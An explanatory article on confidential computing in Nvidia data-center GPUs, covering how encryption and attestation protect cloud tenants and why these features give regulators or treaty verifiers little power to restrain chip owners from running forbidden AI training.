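# Why confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs protects tenants but does not restrain chip owners

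## Who are the parties when an AI workload runs on someone's chips?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a customer run software on another company's machine without that company being able to read or alter the work. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute on it, and whoever runs the machine can normally read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running, that the customer can check remotely.

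Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing, has built confidential computing features into its data-center chips since the H100. Because these features sit in hardware and produce signed evidence, people who work on AI governance have asked whether they could also give an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty body, some control over what the chips run. For the most part they could not. They protect the customer who rents a chip but leave the chip's owner free to run anything. To see why, it helps to know who the parties are and what each can already do.

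### The lab, the cloud company and the regulator

Suppose an AI lab rents 10,000 GPUs from a cloud company to train a large model. The cloud company is the owner, because it holds legal title to the GPUs, and also the operator, because it runs the servers. The lab is the tenant, whose code, data and model run on machines it may never see. Nvidia is the chip maker. A regulator that wants a say in the training run is an outside authority, because it doesn't own, operate or rent the chips. So is a foreign government that has signed a treaty about such runs.

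These parties have very unequal powers. The operator controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines and, in a standard setup, can read their memory. The operator can also open the server's case or cut the power. The tenant can send in code and data and get results back. The chip maker normally takes no part in the run, but it wrote the GPU's low-level software and put secret keys into the chip at the factory. Every signed statement from the chip depends on those keys. The regulator has no technical role, but it can write to the cloud company, with or without legal backing.

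Once a model goes on sale, the people who type prompts into it also have secrets to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, and assumes that each treats the others as possible attackers. The model owner and the data owner are both on the tenant's side, because both want to keep something secret from the company that runs the machines.

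Frontier AI developers normally rent their chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, but it and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic has chip contracts worth about $800 billion and had a computing bill of $8.9 billion for half a year. Less than a third of that bill was for serving customers, so most of the work a regulator might care about is research that customers never see.

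If the lab instead buys the 10,000 GPUs and installs them in its own building, it is the owner, operator and tenant at once. It controls the hypervisor, the power switch and the training code, and has no landlord to hide anything from. The regulator's position is the same as before, except that there is no longer a cloud company with its own legal exposure that could shut off the machines. xAI, the lab that is now part of SpaceX, is a real example of a lab that owns chips, and Epoch AI counts it among the large chip owners. SpaceX has also begun to rent capacity to Anthropic and Google, so one company can be its own tenant on some machines and a landlord on others.

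### Why outsiders want a say

One motive for restraining chip owners is the fear that a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that people who take over a state have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to go along with them, and any of these might refuse. AI systems able to do the work of these people would weaken this check. A small group at the top of a company or government that controlled the most capable systems might then take over without broad support. These systems need a great many chips, so requiring approval from someone outside the group for large runs would hinder it, provided the group could not remove the requirement by itself.

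Treaty verification is another motive. States that agreed to limit dangerous AI development would have strong reasons to cheat, especially if they suspected others of cheating. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, compares chips to the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track, because chips are physical objects from a handful of makers, while a model is a collection of numbers that anyone can copy across a border. Inspectors would have little room for error. In her rough calculation, an operator secretly diverts 1% of a data center's 10,000 GPUs, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Those 100 GPUs would take 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

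Governments that restrict chip exports have the more immediate problem of finding out who holds the chips. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes days and a few thousand dollars, and investigators can take years to expose it. It is less clear how much smuggling affects the overall balance of AI computing power. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and doubted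 that smuggling could come close to making up the difference.

### Keys, hashes, firmware and the root of trust

Both the tenant's protection and most schemes for outside control use the same few building blocks.

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. If the lab encrypts its model before uploading it, the cloud company can't read the file unless someone gives it the key.

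A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. A signature does not hide the message's contents, according to the glossary entry *digital signature* from NIST, the American standards institute. To learn whose public key they have, people rely on a certificate, a signed statement by a trusted party that ties the key to its holder.

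A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards* says that an approved hash function must make it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash, or an input that produces a hash chosen in advance. A hash can therefore serve as a file's fingerprint. If a chip records the hash of its software at start-up (engineers call this record a measurement), a remote party can compare it with the hash of the version it expected.

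Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware before any operating system or application loads. A GPU has its own firmware, separate from the server's, and the chip maker can issue new versions after the sale.

The root of trust is the part of the chip where all later checks begin. The chip starts up in stages, and each stage checks the next before handing over control. No earlier stage can check the first one, so makers tend to build it into the hardware, as read-only code and fixed keys, where malware cannot tamper with it (NIST, *Roots of Trust*, 2016).

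A chip with a root of trust can perform secure boot, meaning it runs only firmware signed with an approved key. This restricts whose firmware the chip runs, but not which models its owner can train.

### Secure from whom?

A vendor who assembles these parts will call the result secure. In *Secrets and Lies*, the security writer Bruce Schneier asks two questions about such claims: secure from whom, and secure against what? He notes that a secure operating system probably won't protect against a hand grenade dropped on the processor or a video camera behind the keyboard. Its designers decided, knowingly or not, which attacks to stop and which to ignore.

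A threat model records that decision as a statement of what a system protects, from whom, and against which attacks. Bellovin writes in *Threat Models* that every security design should begin with the first two questions. The third concerns what the designers assume an attacker can do. RFC 3552, an internet engineering guideline, defines a threat model solely by that assumption, in a passage quoted on an IAB mailing list (2019).

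When the lab in the example rents, memory encryption, one of the main features of a TEE, protects its model. The likely attacker is someone at the cloud company with full administrator rights, who copies the server's memory and gets ciphertext. Memory encryption is strong against this attacker, and its designers had this attacker in mind. The threat model of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, names the "owner/operator/pwner" of the platform as the adversary ("pwner" is slang for an intruder who has taken a machine over). The stated aim is to make attacking code and data inside the TEE not worthwhile for that party. Nvidia's own threat model for its GPUs is similar.

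When the lab owns the chips, the regulator worries that the lab will train a model that the law forbids. The lab can do this without reading anyone else's memory, so the encryption doesn't prevent it, even when it works as designed. If anything, the encryption makes the training run harder for the regulator to see.

The attacker's abilities also change. Gloria Z describes the usual adversary of confidential computing as a dishonest operator or service provider who cuts corners for commercial gain. A treaty's adversary is a state that has physical access to the data centers, its own intelligence services, and perhaps influence over the chip makers. Locked cages and security cameras may deter a rogue employee, but they do little against the party that installed them.

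Confidential computing keeps a cloud company from reading the data of its tenant, the lab, but it does not guarantee that the lab's service will keep running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the company usually still has administration interfaces through which it can shut the service down.

### Reporting and refusing

The regulator needs something other than secrecy, and proposals for governing AI through hardware offer two different mechanisms. A chip can report its state to someone, or it can refuse to work until someone gives permission. In a car, a data recorder does the first by logging what the driver did, and an ignition interlock does the second by keeping the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test.

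CNAS describes an example of each for AI chips. In location verification, a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. This can show an official that the chip is not in China. If the check doesn't show this, or the chip never responds, the chip keeps computing. With offline licensing, the chip needs an active operating license, which is a signed, limited permission that it uses up as it works. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops, whatever its owner wants.

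Attestation is only a report, so a chip that truthfully attests to forbidden software will still run it at full speed. The report has consequences only if somebody reads it and has the means to act. A lab that rents chips can check the attestation before it hands over the key to its encrypted model, and keep the key if something looks wrong. A regulator could also read a report and order the cloud company to end the run. If the lab owns the chips, the regulator can still read the report, but it can only order the lab itself to stop, and must rely on inspectors, fines and the courts to enforce that order.

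Whether reports of violations are enough depends on why someone wants to restrain chip owners. A treaty partner might be content with reliable reports, because its response to a violation would be political anyway. An export official who learned where smuggled chips had gone could at least cut off the reseller. Reports are less useful against a coup. A report that a small group has started a forbidden run helps only while some institution can still stop the group, and the group would be trying to put itself beyond the reach of such institutions. Hardware meant to guard against a coup therefore has to refuse to carry out the forbidden run.

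## What does confidential computing on an Nvidia GPU protect, and how?

A GPU, like any processor, has to decrypt the lab's model and data to work on them. Confidential computing keeps the readable copies where the cloud company's software cannot reach them, inside the server's main processor (the CPU) and in a closed-off region of the GPU's memory. Everything that passes between the two is encrypted.

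### What Nvidia promises the tenant

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes three goals that Nvidia set for the H100, its first GPU with full support for confidential computing. In all three, the adversary is the host, meaning the server's operating system, hypervisor and management controllers, which the operator controls. The first two goals are to prevent the host from reading the tenant's code and data and from altering them. The third is to resist "basic physical attacks". Nertney's example is an interposer, a device plugged in between two components to record the signals that pass between them. Engineers routinely use such recorders to debug new hardware, so a technician at the cloud company could easily get one.

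The white paper also lists the threats that Nvidia tried to stop and those it left out:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software attacks | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Basic physical attacks | Denial of service |
| Rolling software back to an older version | |
| Attacks on the cryptography | |
| Rolling back or replaying data | |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the same two lists for Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation.

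*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the strong attacker that these lists allow for. The attacker may control the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, and can watch and change the traffic between CPU and GPU. It can also try to load other firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, or remove it from the server. Nvidia excludes more invasive physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

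Nvidia excludes denial of service from the threats that confidential computing protects against, because no software can stop the operator from cutting off the network or the power. Nertney assures tenants that the operator gains no secrets this way, because the encryption keys sit in slots that the hypervisor cannot read, and the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

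None of the goals concerns what the tenant computes. Nertney even advertises that existing programs run unchanged in confidential mode.

The tenant's code and data start out in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which the CPU's own TEE shields from the host. The GPU's protection therefore fails if the CPU's does.

### How the GPU starts up

The operator first puts the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. The GPU must then reach a state that the tenant can trust, even though the tenant does not trust the server it sits in.

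Besides the cores that do the mathematics, an H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles routine management and communicates with the driver, the program the CVM uses to operate the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, decrypts and verifies incoming data and wipes memory. Nvidia has published little about these processors, so Gu and colleagues worked out their roles by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

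The start-up is a chain of checks of the kind described in the previous section:

1. Read-only code in the FSP checks the FSP's firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
2. The driver sends the FSP the address of a small first piece of GSP firmware, together with its hash and signature. The FSP copies the piece into the GPU, verifies the signature and lets it run.
3. That first piece loads the main GSP firmware and verifies it in turn.
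4. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an Nvidia engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite. This step happens inside the chip, where outsiders can't observe it.

All of this firmware must carry Nvidia's signature, and the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. An operator therefore can't get the GPU to run altered firmware. The GSP's firmware comes packaged with the driver, however, so Nvidia can change how this processor behaves by issuing a new driver version.

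Nvidia's own accounts differ on which processor sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports. In a 2023 talk, its engineers said the FSP does both. In its patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved the work from one processor to the other as the design evolved. They don't think the difference affects security, since the tenant has to trust both processors anyway.

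### How the CVM and the GPU agree on keys

Data travelling between the CVM and the GPU crosses PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices, where the host can intercept it. Before sending anything secret, the driver in the CVM carries out a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GSP, in which the two send each other messages in the open and end up with a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't compute. The driver must also verify, through attestation, that a real Nvidia GPU is at the other end.

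Both sides derive a set of working keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on the H100. The GSP and SEC2 have six each. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Each engine has four keys, with one for incoming data and one for outgoing data for the tenant's programs, and another two for the driver.

The encryption method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also attaches a tag to each message, which the receiver recomputes. If anyone has changed the message on the way, the tags don't match and decryption fails. A message counter guards against replays. If the host records the 500th encrypted message and sends it again when the receiver expects the 900th, the receiver decrypts it with its own count, 900, and the check fails. The counter also makes identical messages encrypt differently, so the host can't tell when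 the lab sends the same thing twice.

### The protected region and the firewall

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region. Data inside it is unencrypted, which lets the cores work at full speed. Hardware protects the data by controlling what may enter and leave the region.

Data could leave the protected region in two ways. A program running on the GPU might write it to memory outside the region, so once a core has accessed the region, the hardware blocks it from accessing any other memory and raises an error if it tries. The copy engines can also move data out, but they encrypt it as they copy it.

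On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrator can also read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage cells that software uses to operate the hardware. In confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe connection blocks access to the protected region of memory and to nearly all the registers.

Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians manage the machine remotely, even when its main operating system is down. Nertney warns that this controller could give an intruder access to everything in the server. In confidential mode, the H100 gives the controller only anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, because someone who watched the counters could infer what a program was doing. Developers who need the counters can choose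 a mode that keeps both the counters and the encryption on.

After the lab gives up a GPU, the next customer or the operator might also look for traces of its model left in memory. Switching confidential mode on or off requires a reset, during which a lock blocks access to the memory until the firmware has wiped it. The firmware also clears the registers and the smaller on-chip memories. During normal operation, SEC2 wipes pages of memory as the lab's programs free them.

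### One batch of data, there and back

Suppose the lab sends a batch of training text to one of its rented GPUs. The batch arrives over an ordinary encrypted internet connection that ends inside the CVM. The CVM decrypts the batch, and the CPU encrypts whatever the CVM stores in the server's memory, using a key that the hypervisor doesn't have.

The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory either, so the driver software encrypts the batch again with a key it shares with one of the copy engines. The driver puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer (Nvidia calls it a "bounce buffer"), an area of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the batch into the protected region, where the cores can train on it.

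Results return by the same route. When the lab saves a copy of the partly trained model, a copy engine encrypts the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and writes them to a staging buffer. The software in the CVM then checks and decrypts them. If the lab stores the weights on the cloud company's disks, it has to encrypt them itself, for instance with standard disk-encryption software, because the TEE protects only data in use.

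The cloud company never handles readable text or weights. It does learn that the lab is using the machine, and it sees encrypted data coming and going. How much more it can learn depends on how thoroughly Nvidia's software encrypts the data that crosses the staging buffers.

### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers found

Gu and colleagues tested this on a server with eight H100s and two AMD processors. Confidential mode on their machine did not support several GPUs at once, so they assigned one GPU to a CVM. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver and used the hypervisor to read the shared memory that a malicious host would see.

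To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates an attacker on the host and reads every position in the H100's 16-megabyte register space, which takes about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions (roughly 333,000) returned a value. With it on, only 0.02% (1,042) did, and 99.78% returned zero. An attacker can't tell whether a zero means a hidden register or an empty position. Nvidia hasn't published what the 1,042 remaining registers do, and they ask the company to explain why each has to stay readable.

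They then traced the routes by which data moves between the CVM and the GPU. They found six, each with its own format and its own protection:

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Requests to manage the GPU, and the replies | Message headers and queue positions, which it can read and change |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Blocks that the driver reads from or writes to protected memory | Timing, which separates large transfers from small ones |
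| Memory fault reports | Errors such as a program reading beyond its memory | A pointer that moves whenever a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Pages that move between CPU and GPU memory | Queue positions and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders, which it can read but not change, and the completion signals, which it can do both to |
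| CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform | The tenant's programs, data and model weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The command path has the most serious gap. Nertney writes in a white paper that every request and response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but Gu and colleagues found that only the body of each command was encrypted. The headers, and the pointers that mark which command comes next, were unencrypted in shared memory. They are also easy to find. An index at the start of a memory page lists where everything else is, and its first entry is its own address, so an attacker can search memory for a page that begins with its own address. The host can often infer the type of command from the headers. It could also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers, but it can't forge a command.

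The timing leak is smaller. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer who timed them could tell large from small.

The gap in memory wiping exists because the SEC2 hardware can decrypt but cannot encrypt. Its "finished" signals therefore go back to the driver unprotected, and a malicious host could tamper with them. The unified-memory path has a similar weakness in its set-up channel. A host could try to direct SEC2 to the host's own commands, but SEC2 checks the signature on every command and should reject them.

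These results are fairly reassuring for a lab worried about theft. Gu and colleagues report no leak of model weights or training data on the five paths they could inspect. Those paths do reveal information about activity and leave some opportunities to disturb the order of operations. The researchers describe these disturbances as a partial loss of integrity, and they fall short of Nvidia's goal of preventing the host from altering the tenant's work.

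The CUDA path, which carries the lab's model, is harder to judge. The researchers substituted a modified encryption library and saw CUDA fetch the expected keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but their account of how CUDA then uses those keys is, in their words, "reasoned speculation". The account above of the batch's journey relies on Nvidia's description for that part. The tests cover only one generation of chip, and Nvidia's drivers keep changing. Recent versions give memory wiping its own keys, while earlier ones reused another channel's. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia.

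### What Blackwell and Rubin change

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs in a server constantly exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. Nvidia's documents differ on how the H100 protects this traffic. In 2023 Nertney described encrypted transfers over NVLink, through staging buffers in an unprotected part of each GPU's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur's 2025 white paper describes a mode named Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs of a server to a single CVM. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but not traffic over NVLink.

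The later account is more reliable. The 2023 paper accompanied an early-access release and opens with a warning that early versions might not support everything it claimed. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list Protected PCIe as the way to use several Hopper GPUs together. Gu and colleagues also cite a talk in which Nertney himself gave performance as the reason for leaving NVLink unencrypted. No other customer shares the eight GPUs, so an attacker would have to tap the links or the switches between them. A cloud company could still do that because it owns the server.

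Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs in one CVM. The August 2025 white paper describes this eight-GPU mode, but the release notes from the same month still list only single-GPU operation for the B200, a Blackwell chip. By 2026, outside engineers were running the eight-GPU mode.

Nvidia also designed Blackwell to work without staging buffers. Under TDISP, a new industry standard, the CVM can admit a GPU into its trusted area after verifying it. The GPU then reads the CVM's memory directly, over a PCIe link that the hardware encrypts. This would remove the shared memory in which Gu and colleagues found most of their leaks. TDISP needs support from the CPU, the GPU, any switch between them and the operating system, and that support has been slow to arrive. Linux first gained partial support in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing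 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, still had to use staging buffers because TDISP support was not yet shipping for their system.

It is less certain whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's main memory, which is made up of stacks of chips in the same package as the GPU. Nertney says the H100 does not encrypt this memory because common tools such as interposers can't reach it there. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100, another Blackwell chip, adds memory encryption, but they cite no Nvidia document for this and had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid also describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of where encryption happens omits GPU memory. Nvidia's 2025 white paper covers both generations and presents encrypted NVLink and direct PCIe encryption as new in Blackwell, but makes no such claim about memory encryption.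 Without a statement from Nvidia, a cautious tenant should assume that the memory is unencrypted. This makes little practical difference to the lab, since reading the memory would require opening the package, which Nvidia's threat model excludes.

The Rubin generation extends the protected area from a server to a whole rack. Nvidia's product page describes a single security domain that spans 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the system, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts all of those connections. Nvidia now also offers a "bare-metal" version, in which an AI lab runs dedicated machines itself, without a virtual machine, and the company that provides the machines stays outside the trusted boundary. Researchers have not yet examined Rubin as Gu and colleagues examined the H100.

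### What the protection costs

If confidential mode made GPUs much slower, few tenants would use it. Encryption adds delay where data and commands cross a boundary, but it doesn't slow the cores, which work on unencrypted data.

Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential computing reduced performance by 4 to 8% when they ran a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. The loss shrank as they gave the GPU more work at a time. Copying data from the CPU to the GPU slows down much more, to a maximum of about 4 gigabytes per second according to Nertney. A tenant running a trained model notices this mainly at the start, because the weights stay on the GPU once they are loaded.

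For Blackwell, the most detailed figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai. They ran the same jobs on the same eight B200s with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on reduced a well-configured system's output by about 1.5% when it served a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, and by about 3% on eight.

Standard software did far worse, with an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, losing 34 to 39% on a single GPU. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the CPU has to read each token back from the GPU. The GPU normally keeps computing during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocked the next step and left the GPU idle. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process, the loss on a comparable single-GPU job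 fell to around 1%.

The encrypted command channel also adds delay. Sending the GPU one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Another serving program, vLLM, sends about 185 pieces for every token it generates, so the extra time, roughly 12 microseconds per piece, adds up to about 2.3 milliseconds per token. The measured time per token rose by the same amount, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling many small pieces of work into one removes most of this delay.

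NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on the newer B300, depending on the load. Both sets of Blackwell figures come from companies with an interest in reporting low losses, but the figures are close to what Chrapek and colleagues, academics at ETH Zurich, found on the H100. Asad and Grunseid also published their bad results.

Confidential computing slows training more than serving, because the GPUs exchange data at every training step and all of that data must be encrypted. On eight B200s, training steps took 11 to 13% longer in the standard 16-bit number format and 24% longer in an 8-bit format that normally saves time. Software can't reduce the delay much, because it comes from the encrypted links.

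These measurements cover only one server. The lab's 10,000 GPUs would fill 1,250 servers of that size, which would also have to exchange data over the network. GPUs normally send data straight from their own memory to the network card. Confidential mode blocks this, so on the systems tested so far the data has to pass through the CPU and its staging buffers at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without the protection. A lab that serves a finished model from a single server can use confidential computing with almost no loss of performance, but a training run across a whole data center could lose far more than the 11 to 13% measured inside one machine.

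## What does GPU attestation prove, and to whom?

The encryption described above protects the lab only if the other end is a real Nvidia GPU in confidential mode. The lab can't see the machine it rents, and an ordinary status message from the server would pass through software that the cloud company controls and could use to fake the message. With attestation, the GPU signs the evidence of its identity and mode with a key that the cloud company doesn't have.

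The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standard, defines the terms engineers use for this exchange. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks it, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. In one of the standard's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine unless the machine is known to be in a good state. In the rental example, the GPU is the attester and the lab is the relying party. The lab can run Nvidia's verification software itself or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service in the cloud.

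### One attestation from start to finish

The verifier's software picks a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and asks the GPU for a signed report that includes it. Without the nonce, the cloud company could save a report made with confidential mode on, switch the mode off and send the lab the old report. As a second defense against such replays, Nvidia's service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects another request that uses the same nonce for the same GPU, according to Nertney.

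The GPU then signs its report. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique private key, called the identity key, into the fuses of each H100 and destroys every other copy. At each full reset, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Without a signature, a program on the server could pose as an H100, and the lab would send its model to that program.

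A signature shows only that the signer held a certain key, so the verifier also has to establish whose key it is. Gu and colleagues traced a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key's certificate through the identity key's and two intermediate ones to Nvidia's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because an attacker who had tampered with the driver could otherwise supply a false root and sign a chain of forged certificates under it.

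The verifier also checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Someone who extracted the identity key from a single GPU could sign convincing reports for a machine that isn't a GPU. Nvidia can revoke that key's certificate so that verifiers reject those reports.

The verifier then checks the measurements. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and a separate block that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those two versions and compares them with the records. This step is needed even with secure boot, which guarantees that Nvidia signed the firmware, because an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature and the lab needs to know which version it is getting. Nvidia can withdraw a version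 by revoking the certificate on that version's reference values.

If the lab uses Nvidia's service, it receives the results as a token, a short signed file with an expiry time. The token travels over the cloud company's network, where someone could change a fail into a pass if the file weren't signed. The expiry time limits how long an old pass can be reused. A sample token from Intel's own service, which checks the CPU and the GPUs together, expires 300 seconds after issue (Intel, 2026).

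The procedure for a single Blackwell GPU is identical, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

### What a pass establishes

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that a token can contain. Most entries record whether one of the checks above succeeded. The others describe the GPU, and Intel's sample gives typical values for a Blackwell chip:

| Claim | Sample value | What the lab learns |
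|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 | What kind of chip responded |
| Unique identifier | A 48-digit number | Which individual chip responded |
| Nonce | The number sent | The report is a reply to this request |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Which driver release the GPU's firmware came with |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Which start-up firmware it runs |
| Secure boot | True | The GPU checked its firmware's signatures |
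| Debugging | Disabled | Nobody can use the debugging features to look inside |
| Measurement result | Success | The measurements match Nvidia's reference values |

A pass therefore shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU, running known firmware in confidential mode, responded to this request. The evidence for confidential mode is partly indirect. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists developer mode, which leaves the performance counters on, as one cause of mismatched measurements. If confidential mode is off, the verifier may be unable to fetch a report.

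A passing attestation describes the GPU at the moment it signed the report. The lab can rely on it somewhat longer, because nobody can change the GPU's firmware without a reset, and a reset destroys the keys that the GPU shares with the lab's confidential virtual machine (CVM). As long as the encrypted connection works, the lab knows that nobody has reset the GPU since. A regulator who receives a copy of the token has no such connection and can't tell whether the operator reset the GPU a minute later. The regulator should also choose the nonce itself, since otherwise the lab decides when the GPU signs the report.

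Every step relies on Nvidia, which makes the chip, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the verification service. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in an attested enclave, which offers some protection against tampering. The same page discloses that Nvidia collects users' IP addresses and their GPUs' unique identities, so Nvidia also learns something from each check.

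Customers can avoid sending their evidence to Nvidia. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a version of attestation for sites cut off from the internet, with reference values and revocation data stored locally. Nertney warns that this data can go stale, in which case a verifier might accept a certificate that Nvidia has since revoked. Either way, the reference values come from Nvidia, and they are hashes of firmware that is mostly closed. A match shows that the GPU runs what Nvidia released, but the customer has to trust Nvidia about what that firmware does. An American lab that already buys or rents Nvidia's chips may not mind trusting Nvidia on this, but a rival government relying on the same report to verify a treaty probably would.

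### What the GPU's report leaves out

The current version of Nvidia's list has six claims about the request as a whole and 31 about each GPU. None identifies the model the GPU is running or the purpose of the work. If the lab used its GPUs for weather forecasts in March and an illegal training run in April, the tokens from both months could be identical except for nonces, dates and signatures.

Nvidia's tokens also have no entry for how much computing the GPU has done, whether it was AI work, or whether a training dataset contains high-risk content. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that future chips issue signed measurements of the computation used in a training run, which a regulator could compare with a legal threshold. It also proposes certificates that would distinguish AI work from other computing, and checks for high-risk content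 in training datasets.

The unique identifier identifies a chip but not its owner. A regulator would need sales records to connect the two, and those records stop being useful once someone resells the chip through a shell company. GPU attestation also doesn't establish where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the CVM's attestation doesn't either. The paper considers this a security problem even for tenants, because the protection assumes that nobody is tampering with the hardware, and a tenant can't tell whether the machine is in a guarded data center or an attacker's workshop.

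### Adding the workload's software

The GPU's report doesn't even cover all of Nvidia's own software. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user found that attestation still passed after they modified the driver inside a CVM. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver program, which runs on the CPU. The driver handles the keys for the encrypted connection, so a malicious driver could leak the lab's data while the GPU passed every check.

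To rule this out, the lab needs a second report, from the CPU, about the CVM. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's processors produce one. As the server loads the CVM into memory, a security processor inside the CPU updates a running hash for each page:

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

Each result feeds into the next, so a change to one byte, or to the order of the pages, changes the final value. In a typical launch, this value covers the CVM's start-up firmware, the Linux kernel and its settings, a small initial file system and the starting state of the CPU. It doesn't cover programs that the CVM later loads from disk or downloads. The lab can also verify the programs on disk by having the measured kernel check the disk's contents against a known hash.

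The CVM can also put 64 bytes of its choice into the CPU's report, enough for a nonce or the hash of a longer document. For instance, software in the CVM could hash the model weights it has loaded, list that hash in a document, and put the document's hash in the report. Together, the GPU's and CPU's reports could then show a regulator which model the lab had loaded on a machine with genuine, protected GPUs.

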